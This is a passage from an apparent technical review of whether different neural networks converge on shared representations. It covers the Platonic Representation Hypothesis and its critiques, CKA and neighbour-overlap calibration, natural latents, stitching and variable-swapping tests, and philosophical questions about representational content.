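The second test was whether the translated activations changed what the target model wrote. The target received only the prompt "Answer:". At a middle layer, the researcher replaced the activations at the last position with the translated ones and let the model write up to 25 tokens. The trial counted as a success if the target's own activations for the new text were closest to those for the original question. As a control, the researcher inserted the translated activations of a different question.

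| Source → target | Right question found from activations | Right question found from generated text | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Phi-3-mini | 45% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2 → Mistral-7B | 50% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Phi-3-mini → Mistral-7B | 45% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 → FLAN-T5 | 5% | not tested | not tested |

Activations for the right question were therefore recoverable for all three pairs of left-to-right models, but only one pair showed an effect on the text. That effect rests on 7 successes in 30 trials and only just reaches statistical significance (*p* = 0.047, corrected for testing three pairs). Even the successful outputs matched the question only loosely. In one, Phi-3-mini received the activations for "What is the square of 9?" and wrote about the area of a triangle.

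The failures with Mistral-7B don't show that its representation is incompatible with the others. The experiment replaced a single vector in a prompt that otherwise contained no information about the question, whereas ordinary stitching replaces the activations at every position. Cárdenas Piepereit also lists the choice of layer, the difference in model size and the compressed weights of the larger models as possible causes. The result with FLAN-T5 fits the idea that reading direction matters, but it comes from one pair of models and 20 questions.

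## Whether larger models converge on one representation

Comparisons between architectures find agreement by some measures and not by others. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that networks become more alike as they improve, converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" even when they have different objectives and training data, or when some are trained on images and others on text. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, images and sentences are shadows of the same world. Bansal and colleagues' Anna Karenina picture also holds that successful networks end up alike, and Huh and colleagues add that this is because they model the same world.

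Huh and colleagues propose three causes. First, each added task or batch of data rules out some representations, so fewer remain that suit them all. Second, if there is a best representation, a larger network is more likely to be able to express it and to find it in training. Third, deep networks tend to fit data in simple ways, and they expect this tendency to strengthen with size. The third cause matters because fitting the data does not by itself determine the geometry of the representation, as Braun and colleagues' elephant showed.

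Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence is exact. The world is a sequence of discrete events, and each event has exactly one image and one caption. One network receives only images and another only captions. Each learns to distinguish pairs of inputs that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random, by giving likely pairs a high dot product. The best dot product for inputs *a* and *b* is, up to a constant, their pointwise mutual information:

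log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))]

P(*a*, *b*) is the probability of drawing *a* and *b* as a nearby pair. If each makes up 10% of observations and together they make up 5% of nearby pairs, the value is log(0.05/(0.1 × 0.1)), or about 1.6. Because every event has one image and one caption, these probabilities are the same for both networks. Their tables of dot products therefore differ only by a constant, which centering removes, so CKA between the two networks would be 1.

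Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument strictly holds only for one-to-one observations, and real captions leave out most of what is in a picture. In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) add that language models don't learn by contrasting pairs in this way. They also note that a few thousand units can reproduce a table covering billions of inputs only if the table has a simple structure, and they know of no evidence that it does. In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang use a different argument to prove that certain deep linear networks of different widths and depths, trained on different data by stochastic gradient descent, learn exactly the same representation up to a rotation at every pair of layers. Most of the best solutions don't have this property, so the training method must select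 the ones that do. The proof doesn't cover networks with nonlinear layers.

### Counting shared neighbours

Huh and colleagues compared networks using a score called mutual nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, they found the *k* nearest other inputs in each network, counted how many appeared in both lists, and divided by *k*. They then averaged the result over all inputs. To compare an image model with a language model, they used captioned pictures and compared each picture's neighbours in the image model with its caption's neighbours in the language model.

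With *n* inputs, each of the *k* neighbours in the first list has a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being in an unrelated second list, so the average score, which is the null baseline, is the same. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, it is about 0.01. Unlike CKA's baseline, it does not depend on the width of the layers.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models on photographs of places. Models that did well on more of the tasks in a standard benchmark shared more neighbours with one another. On 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, the better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of vision models. Better vision models also overlapped more with language models. The language models with the most overlap tended to do better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

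The highest overlap between vision and language was only 0.16, so the two models shared, on average, between one and two of an input's ten neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. They also tried CKA and found only a very weak trend.

### The calibrated re-analysis

Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the vision-language comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using the same 1,024 image-caption pairs. They compared 17 vision transformers with language models from three families, giving 204 model pairs. For each model pair they took the highest score over all combinations of layers, as Huh and colleagues had done. The number of units per input ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance alone could give the largest models much higher CKA scores than the smallest. They therefore calibrated each maximum against shuffled captions.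 The table gives the correlation between each measure's score and the language models' capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of ten nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKA restricted to shared near neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

RBF CKA with a small bandwidth, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no agreement above chance. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, named after Aristotle's work on relations, which holds that networks are converging on which inputs are near each other but not on how far apart they are. They also compared language models with video models and found a clear trend for neighbours but none for CKA.

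The Aristotelian hypothesis is weaker than the Platonic one, since networks that agree on all distances must agree on neighbours, but networks that agree on neighbours can differ on distances. This happens in the four-input example if each input is replaced with two almost identical photographs. In both networks, every photograph's nearest neighbour is the other photograph in its pair, so the overlap for *k* = 1 is perfect, but CKA is still 0.5 because the networks arrange the four pairs differently. CKA can also be high when the neighbours differ. If two networks split 1,000 inputs into the same two distant groups of 500 but arrange the inputs within each group independently, CKA is close to 1, while the overlap of ten neighbours is about 0.02.

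Gröger and colleagues describe their hypothesis as a refinement of the Platonic one, not a refutation. Some trend in CKA also remains, with a correlation of 0.45, so their finding removes most of the evidence for global convergence.

### Calibration can hide a trend

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the calibration itself may have removed part of that evidence. The chance level of CKA varies by layer and is highest where the activations have the largest effective dimension. When researchers calibrate the maximum CKA over layers, the threshold follows the layer with the highest chance level, even if the real agreement is in another layer.

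Suppose a small language model's best CKA with a vision model is 0.40 and the highest chance level of any layer is 0.10. Its calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.10)/0.90, or 0.33. A larger model reaches 0.50 at a layer where chance is also 0.10, but chance is 0.35 at another layer, so its calibrated score is (0.50 − 0.35)/0.65, or 0.23. The larger model appears less aligned, although its score would be 0.44 if calibrated with the chance level of the layer that reached 0.50.

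Shi and colleagues tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and the highest CKA score, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Raw maximum | Calibrated maximum |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend persisted only in Pythia, where raw scores grew faster than the threshold. Debiased CKA has a chance level of 0 at every layer, and calibration changed its trend by at most 0.06 in any family. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its sign in all four families.

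This reopens the question of global convergence but doesn't settle it. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a significant trend. The results also depend on how the activations are preprocessed. When Huh and colleagues clipped extreme activations and then scaled each vector to unit length, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer was 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. When Shi and colleagues only scaled the vectors, the trends became −1.00 and −0.92. The Aristotelian hypothesis rests on the neighbour trend, which was no more robust to this change than the CKA trend.

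### Relations or distances

CKA and neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA depends on all pairs of inputs and on the size of their similarities, while neighbour overlap depends only on which inputs are nearby. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these differences with a measure that covers the whole data set but doesn't compare distances. For each model, they built a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the inputs with the smallest total length (1,023 links for 1,024 inputs). Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

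On the same 204 pairs of models, the trees agreed more than chance every time, and the agreement generally rose with model size, even after calibration. The researchers then made both scores stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight,

exp(−|log *D*₁ − log *D*₂| / τ),

where *D*₁ and *D*₂ are its lengths in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common range. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1 and nearly 0 at τ = 0.01. At these three settings, neighbour overlap kept 86%, 39% and 6% of its value, and tree overlap kept 83%, 35% and 6%. Any such weighting has to lower the scores. The more informative result is that the rise with model size also flattened, at both scales. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

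Shi and colleagues dispute the global half of this claim. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, because otherwise replacing one of the input's longer links with that one would shorten the tree. These nearest-neighbour links made up about 85% of each tree and about 88% of the links that two models shared. Tree overlap and neighbour overlap therefore measure largely the same thing, so the rank correlation of 0.968 that You and colleagues reported between them is weak evidence that local and global agreement go together. The remaining links, which join separate groups of inputs, agreed more than chance in at least 93% of model pairs, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this agreement grows with model size.

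They also tested a natural reading of the Aristotelian hypothesis, that two models put all distances in the same order and differ only by a nonlinear rescaling. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a small idealized model, where two different contrastive training objectives lead to the same order of distances, but one turns each squared distance *D* into 2(1 − e^(−*D*/2*t*)), where *t* is a training setting. CKA between the two stays below 1 however much data they have. Real vision and language models did not fit this account. Replacing a straight-line fit between their squared distances with any increasing curve explained at most about 0.1% more of the discrepancy, so the models differ in the order of many distances and not only in their size.

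### How near is near

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 inputs, which are the nearest 1%, are too coarse a measure to support a claim about local structure. In a small collection, a photograph of a car may have the same neighbour in both models because there are few other cars. In a large one, its nearest neighbour may be a car in the same pose in the vision model and a caption about the same make of car in the language model, so the neighbours differ even though both are reasonable.

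Koepke and colleagues kept the same 1,024 queries and enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and those in a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models for the same kind of data kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections, so the fall is not inevitable. The vision-language overlap was stable when they compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of a fixed ten neighbours. Similarly, on a million image-caption pairs, the trend with language-model strength vanished for ten neighbours and returned for the nearest 1%.

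Shi and colleagues found a similar fall on another data set, from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew from 256 to 16,384 images, and attribute it at least partly to a change of scale. With ten neighbours, a larger collection tests agreement at shorter distances, so the scores for small and large collections measure different things. Koepke and colleagues go further, concluding from a separate analysis of ImageNet photographs that vision and language models agree on broad categories but organise the images within a category differently. Neither paper's results support the Aristotelian hypothesis if "local" means fine distinctions between similar things.

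Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models to check the prediction that stronger language models would keep moving closer to vision models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average overlap did. On two benchmarks that Huh and colleagues had used, the trend partly continued.

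The best reply to the finding about newer models is *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), in which Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues compared 21 language models with a vision model on several data sets. They correlated neighbour overlap with the language models' scores on a test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, which are short and noisy, and 0.66 on DOCCI, a set of photographs with long, careful descriptions, with or without calibration. Shortening the DOCCI descriptions to a tenth of their length only lowered the correlation to 0.59, so clean, relevant captions seem to matter more than long ones. Overlap did not track scores on a mathematics test.

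The amount of agreement also depends on the captions. On DOCCI and another set of human-written captions, Herbst and colleagues found an overlap above 0.3 between separately trained vision and language models. This was more than the overlap between the image and text parts of CLIP, a model trained to match the two. Models for the same kind of data reached about 0.5. Huh and colleagues had predicted that two models can agree only as far as their inputs carry the same information, and had found more overlap with denser captions. The new results support that part of the hypothesis. But they come from 1,024 images and ten neighbours, so by themselves they don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse. Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions stopped increasing agreement after 100 to 250 words, well before vision and language models agreed as closely as two vision models do.

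### Shared attributes with different strengths

Bangachev and colleagues suggest why neighbours could agree across models when distances don't. They suppose that each input has a few of many possible attributes, that every good model represents these attributes as directions, and that models differ in how strongly they represent each one. If the directions are nearly perpendicular, the dot product of two inputs' representations is roughly a sum over the attributes the inputs share.

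For example, suppose a cat has the attributes animal, furry and indoors, a dog has animal, furry and outdoors, and a car has machine, metal and outdoors. In a model that represents every attribute with strength 1, the dot product is 2 for cat and dog, 1 for dog and car, and 0 for cat and car. If a second model represents "furry" with strength 2, these values become 5, 1 and 0, and the dog is still closest to the cat. If it instead represents "outdoors" with strength 2, they become 2, 4 and 0, and the dog is closest to the car. The explanation therefore requires that strengths don't vary too much between models.

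To test whether models share attributes, Bangachev and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 30 sets of activations from text, image and combined models. If models do share attributes, their sparse features should agree more than the original activations. They did in most pairs, and the gains were largest between different kinds of model. Some of the gain may depend on the researchers' choices of how many features could be active for each kind of model and which features to discard for being active too often or too rarely. Subtracting each model's average activation also raised agreement. For single English words, language models and text-embedding models agreed more on common words than on rare ones. Agreement fell roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as it would if rare words had noisier representations.

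Gröger and colleagues attribute the higher CKA of wide models to chance, whereas Bangachev and colleagues argue that a wide layer lets attribute directions be closer to perpendicular, which reduces interference between attributes and makes models truly more alike. The directions that their autoencoders found were closer to perpendicular in wider models. Both effects can occur together. Shuffling the inputs measures the similarity due to chance directly, on real activations, and any similarity due to less interference would remain after calibration.

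### What neighbour agreement implies for stitching and anchors

Two networks can have identical nearest neighbours and still be impossible to stitch. In the example with twin photographs, the sender has features a and b, the receiver has a and c, and each photograph's nearest neighbour is its twin in both networks. An affine stitch cannot recover c from a and b, so the stitched network fails if the receiver's answer depends on c. Comparing nearest neighbours doesn't measure how the four pairs are arranged, and the receiver's task depends on that arrangement.

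Stitching can also work when two networks give an input different nearest neighbours, because an affine layer can undo stretching that changes which inputs are closest. Shi and colleagues give a condition for neighbours to stay the same. For example, if a map stretches squared distances by up to four times as much in one direction as in another, an input's ten nearest neighbours are sure to stay the same only if the eleventh is more than four times as far away as the tenth, in squared distance. They estimate that the gap is typically a few percent, so even mild stretching could replace some neighbours without affecting the best stitch.

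Huh and colleagues cite successful stitches between vision and language models as evidence for convergence. In one of these, Merullo and colleagues found that a single linear map from a vision model into a language model was enough for captioning images and answering questions about them. This is good evidence that a linear map can extract what the language model needs from the vision model's activations, but weaker evidence that the two models arrange their inputs alike, because the map was trained.

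Anchor methods have no trained stitching layer, so they depend more on the original geometry, and it is not enough for two networks to rank the anchors in the same order. Suppose one network gives an input cosine similarities of 0.60 and 0.80 with two anchors, and another gives the squares of these, 0.36 and 0.64. The order is the same, but a decoder trained on the first network would receive values it was not trained on. A classifier may tolerate that, but a decoder that rebuilds images probably won't. You and colleagues found that distances agree much less than neighbours, which is a reason to expect trouble when swapping decoders between vision and language models.

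*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) uses the anchor method to justify neighbour overlap as a measure. If two models' cosines with enough varied anchors matched exactly, their neighbours by cosine would match too, but a swap between models can work with a much looser match. Moschella and colleagues' two vision transformers shared few neighbours even though the cosine between their relative representations was high.

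## What a high similarity score implies about shared abstractions

Agreement between networks, whether on distances or only on neighbours, supports the natural abstraction hypothesis only as far as the hypothesis predicts it and other explanations don't. To make the predictions explicit, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, split Wentworth's claim of convergence into parts:

- Most cognitive systems learn subsets of one small set of abstractions.
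- This set is roughly discrete, with few intermediate versions of each abstraction.
- General-purpose systems can learn any abstraction in the set once they need it.
- Humans and machine-learning models are both among these systems.

Their example of discreteness is a rotating gear. One system might track the gear's speed and another its temperature, but the hypothesis predicts that hardly any will track a blend, such as three times the speed plus twice the temperature.

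CKA, stitching and relative representations are poor tests of whether two networks share abstractions. Suppose speed and temperature vary independently and by equal amounts. If one network records only speed and another records only the sum of speed and temperature, the CKA between them is 0.5, the same as in the four-input example, where each network merely lacks a feature that the other has. If one network has a unit for speed and a unit for temperature, while the other has units for their sum and difference, the two differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a scale factor. CKA is then 1, an affine stitch is perfect, and the relative representations match.

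### Natural latents

A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- Mediation: given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for all the dependence between them.
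- Redundancy: X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container nearly meets both conditions. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the molecules in one chunk provide almost no further information about those in a distant chunk.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Bob's latent also mediates between X₁ and X₂. They prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses, if and only if hers is natural.

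Naturalness is enough because it makes Alice's latent a function of Bob's. By redundancy, Alice's latent can be written both as f₁(X₁) and as f₂(X₂). X₁ and X₂ are independent given Bob's latent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Since these two are always equal, Alice's latent is independent of itself given Bob's, which is possible only if it is constant for each value of Bob's latent.

Naturalness is also necessary, because Bob could use X₁ itself as a latent. Given X₁, nothing about X₁ remains uncertain, so mediation holds trivially. Alice's latent can be a function of Bob's only if X₁ alone determines it. By the same argument, X₂ alone must also determine it.

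The guarantee is only that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's. If Alice's latent is the temperature, Bob's might contain the temperature plus the position of every molecule in one chunk, and Alice couldn't recover those positions from the temperature. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin flip. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

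### What the theory leaves open

This theorem answers some of the critique that Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote two years earlier. They objected, for example, that earlier results held only in infinite limits, such as for information that survives over unlimited distance. A gear's speed matters to someone a few feet away but not to anyone in another galaxy, so the useful abstractions lie at finite distances. The new theorem's error bounds apply to finite systems like Carol's coin.

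Their objection about the choice of variables still stands. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, both left or both right. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist could describe the same system using the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance doesn't reveal the side, so the redundancy is gone. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. A defender can reply that physical influence is local, which favours dividing the world into regions of space, but physicists use both descriptions.

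The most important objection for similarity scores is that information theory does not account for how information is encoded. It measures whether one quantity determines another, but not how hard it is to compute one from the other. Chan, Lang and Jenner give the example of a scrambling function that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. The scrambled message contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle.

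Chan, Lang and Jenner also pointed out that no theorem shows that training leads systems to use natural abstractions, or that the abstractions are discrete. On the first point, Wentworth and Lorell argue informally that a system that must predict one part of the world from another through a narrow channel will tend to keep only the natural latent, because it is the smallest quantity that mediates between the two parts. This argument fits language models, which predict later text from earlier text, better than image classifiers, which never have to predict one part of a picture from another, but most CKA and stitching evidence comes from classifiers.

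### Which condition the scores test

CKA, stitching and relative representations all use whole inputs and whole layers, so none of them tests mediation or redundancy. To test redundancy, a researcher would have to give a network one part of an input at a time and check whether each part yields the same value of some variable. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bicycle, which can be seen in almost any small patch of the picture. To test mediation, the researcher would have to check that the parts are independent given the variable.

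A perfect stitch, as *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines it, meets a condition that resembles mediation, because once the sender's activations are known, the receiver's activations add no information about the answer. But mediation concerns two parts of the world, whereas a network could meet the stitching condition with a variable that exists only because a data set has certain labels.

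The scores bear more directly on the theorem's conclusion, that one latent is a function of another. But finding some function shows very little, because if two layers each give every test input a different activation vector, a lookup table converts either into the other, whatever the networks learned. Researchers therefore allow only simple maps, such as rotations or affine maps. A high score shows that a simple map exists, which is more than the theorem guarantees, but it doesn't show that the quantity being mapped is a natural latent.

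### How far a score moves the odds

A score is evidence for shared abstractions only if it would probably have been lower without them. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result | shared) / P(result | not shared)

The likelihood ratio for a successful stitch is the probability of success if two networks share concepts, divided by the probability of success if they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that these probabilities are 95% and 90%. A success then multiplies the odds that the networks share concepts by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises an initial probability of 50% to 51%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.10, or 0.5, which lowers the same initial probability to 33%.

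Repeating the test helps only if the results are independent. Ten independent successes would multiply the odds by 1.7. But if all ten stitches succeeded because every network sorts images into the same classes, they would provide little more evidence than one success.

"Not shared" covers several possibilities, and a stitch is more likely to succeed under some than others. Suppose that 90% of the time, networks that don't share concepts merely cluster inputs by label, and a stitch between them succeeds 99% of the time. Otherwise they have nothing in common, and it succeeds 9% of the time. The overall success rate without shared concepts is again 90%. The table starts from even odds that the networks share concepts and shows how a successful stitch and one further control would change those odds.

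| Evidence | Odds that the networks share concepts |
|---|---|
| Successful stitch | 1.06 to 1 |
| Successful stitch, and a control rules out "nothing in common" | 1.07 to 1 |
| Successful stitch, and a control rules out clustering by label | 106 to 1 |

Shuffled inputs, for example, control for "nothing in common" but leave the more plausible rival untouched.

The denominator of the likelihood ratio, the chance of success without shared features, has to be estimated from networks known to use different features. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, the colour networks always stitched into the digit network, so this chance was close to 1 for those networks. Athanasiadis and colleagues' stricter version of stitching detected the sender network that relied on a coloured pixel, so success on that test would have a much higher likelihood ratio, but only a few kinds of network have been tested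 this way.

### Rival explanations and their controls

Four explanations compete with shared natural abstractions in nearly every comparison.

| Rival explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Same data | train the networks on collections from different sources, not only on different samples of one collection |
| Same objective | keep the images and train one network on labels, another on captions or no labels |
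| Similar architectures | compare different families, and compare untrained copies of the same networks |
| Clustering by label | test inputs on which the features that predict the label come apart, and check agreement within each class |

Similarity between networks may depend mostly on their training data. Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI researcher who had trained many generative models and observed that nearly all of them, whatever their architecture, converge to the same point if they train long enough on the same data set. The remark is informal, but it fits Draper and colleagues' suggestion that the training set may matter more than the design of a convolutional network. Training on a different data set should preserve concepts that come from the world but not those that come from quirks of the original collection.

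*An Ontology of Representations*, a LessWrong post, extends the argument to all the data that people collect. On this view, models converge on statistical patterns in the world as human instruments and theories record it. Two collections of photographs from different websites would then be a weak control, because people chose what to photograph in both. A stronger control would use a different sensor, such as sonar. If correct, the objection would weaken the claim that a wide variety of minds would share these concepts much more than the claim that machines trained on human data share human concepts.

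The comparison of 64 vision models found that the training objective affected the consistency of CKA scores more than architecture did. A ResNet and a transformer trained on the same labelled photographs therefore differ in what seems to be the less important respect. Comparing them also fails to rule out three of the four rival explanations. Networks with different data, objectives and architectures would be a better test, but if they turned out to be dissimilar, the researcher would have to vary one factor at a time to find out which difference was responsible.

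Even after all four controls, the shared pressures of learning could explain the agreement, as *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* argues. One reader of the post replied that these pressures, to predict well and to save time and memory, are nearly universal, so concepts that follow from them alone would be as natural as the hypothesis needs. A researcher could test the two views by changing some other pressure, since the concepts should survive if only the universal pressures matter. Such a change made a difference in Fort and colleagues' classifiers, which were trained on several resolutions at once.

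### Low scores between networks that share a concept

Scores can also be too low. Suppose two networks represent a whole-number temperature from 0 to 100 degrees, with all 101 values equally common. One network uses a single unit whose activation is the temperature. The other has 101 units, one for each degree, and activates only the one that matches the temperature. Each representation determines the other exactly, yet the CKA between them is 1/√100, or 0.1.

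An affine map can convert the second network's 101 units into the first network's single number by multiplying each unit by its degree and summing. In the other direction, the best affine map reproduces only 1% of the variance. If the receiver's task is to detect exactly 37 degrees, the stitch fails, because an affine function of temperature can't peak at 37. The nearest neighbours also differ, since 36 and 38 are closest to 37 in the first network, while all other temperatures are equally far from it in the second.

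A low score is therefore weak evidence against a shared concept unless there is reason to expect both networks to encode it the same way. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* makes the more general point that two representations may look different under simple maps and identical under more flexible ones. More flexible maps would find the shared concept in the temperature example, but they also make it easier for unrelated networks to match.

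### Swapping one variable between networks

A stricter test changes one quantity inside a network and checks whether the network behaves accordingly. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) does this across two networks. It builds on distributed alignment search, which looks inside a single network for a group of directions that act like one variable in a program.

In Grant's main task, a network reads between 1 and 20 object tokens and then a trigger, and must produce the same number of response tokens. Suppose one network has read three objects and another seven. If the second network's count can replace the first's, the first should now respond seven times. The procedure is as follows:

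1. Freeze both networks and give each its own rotation matrix, Q₁ and Q₂, with a scale factor.
2. Rotate the target's activation vector h₁ and the source's vector h₂.
3. Replace the first few coordinates of the rotated target vector with those of the rotated source vector, and keep the rest.
4. Rotate the result back and let the target network continue from there.
5. Train the two matrices so that the target behaves as it would if its count had the source's value.
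6. Test on new examples, and report the accuracy in the worst direction of transfer.

For networks of equal width, the new vector is

h′ = Q₁⁻¹[(I − D)Q₁h₁ + DQ₂h₂],

where D keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. Training includes swaps in both directions and swaps between two inputs to the same network, which encourages the chosen coordinates to contain the count and nothing else.

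Ordinary stitching replaces the whole vector, so the stitching layer can use information in the sender that the sender ignores. The layer also needs to find only one activation vector that produces each answer. Model Alignment Search replaces only part of the target's vector, and the inserted part has to work with the rest. In Grant's comparison on gated recurrent units (GRUs), a kind of recurrent network, Model Alignment Search needed at least four dimensions to work well, while stitching was nearly perfect with a map of only two.

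Grant also compared the method with CKA and representational similarity analysis:

- Between GRUs from different seeds, representational similarity analysis gave a low score for the layer that first encodes each token, although the swaps worked. Part of the cause was its use of rank correlation, since ordinary correlation gave a score near the maximum.
- Between GRUs and small transformers, the hidden states looked fairly similar by CKA and representational similarity analysis, but the swaps mostly failed.

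The second result occurs because a GRU carries its count forward in the hidden state, while these transformers recompute the count from the whole sequence at each step. Changing the hidden state at one position therefore doesn't change what the transformer reads later. The failure shows that the two networks use different procedures. It doesn't show that the transformer lacks a concept of number, because both networks still work out how many objects they have seen.

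GRUs trained on different number tasks also encoded numbers differently. In one task the response was the count's remainder after division by 4, and in another it was the count rounded to a multiple of 3. This is only weak evidence against natural abstractions, because computing a remainder doesn't require the full count. The tasks are simple and Grant used few seeds. Grant also acknowledges that the method can't rule out irrelevant activity in the swapped coordinates.

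A successful swap also gives little evidence of how each network computed the variable. On images where colour and digit go together, Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks could successfully exchange a "class" variable. A researcher would have to swap a variable from earlier in the computation, such as the shape of the digit, to reveal the difference.

The results of causal tests also depend on the choice of map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any network perfectly to any algorithm, under fairly weak assumptions, such as that different inputs produce different activations. With nonlinear maps, swaps gave the predicted behaviour more than 80% of the time even in randomly initialised models. Grant's rotations avoid this problem, but they would also fail to match the two encodings of temperature.

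*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit without relying on geometry. An interpretation is a simpler causal model that has nearly the same output as the circuit and responds to changes in the same way, so changing the circuit and then simplifying it gives the same result as simplifying it and then making the corresponding change. By that standard, both temperature networks could have the interpretation "store the temperature, then answer", although a test must still specify which maps between circuit and model it allows.

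### Similar geometry and different content

Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that even if the scores were free of error, similar geometry wouldn't determine what the representations are about. For example, one network might read thermometers and another speedometers, each recording its reading in a single neuron. If a researcher pairs 10 degrees with 10 kilometres an hour, 20 with 20, and so on, CKA is 1, although one network represents temperature and the other speed.

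Giving both networks the same inputs rules out this example but doesn't remove the difficulty. Landau and Keren draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs whenever someone sees a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog or horse in poor light", so the person isn't mistaken when a horse causes it. The state also correlates with the pattern of light on the retina. Correlation alone doesn't determine which of these the state represents. Two networks with identical activations could both represent dogs, dog-like outlines, or photographs that people label "dog".

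Landau and Keren treat the inflated CKA scores of wide layers as a practical consequence of this problem. The two are better treated separately because, although calibration can remove chance agreement, even a perfectly calibrated score would leave it just as uncertain what content the networks share.

The best reply to Landau and Keren's objection is that the natural abstraction hypothesis does not need a theory of content, because Wentworth and Lorell's theorem is only about whether one agent's latent can be computed from another's. Landau and Keren allow a modest version of the Platonic hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of their observations, but they object to the stronger claim that models recover the structure of reality.

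One defence of the stronger claim is that a state's content depends on what the system does with it. Landau and Keren discuss this view through the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that internal states acquire content when they reliably guide successful behaviour, including learned behaviour. A network's training history could then provide a basis for calling a state mistaken, which a correlation lacks. If a horse triggered the dog state, that would be an error because it leads to the wrong action. Swapping a variable between networks tests part of this view by showing how later layers use a state.

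On the functional view, though, a classifier's dog state might represent "what people label a dog" rather than dogs themselves, because training rewarded the label. To tell which it represents, a researcher would need cases where the two differ, such as dogs that the labellers consistently mistook for wolves.
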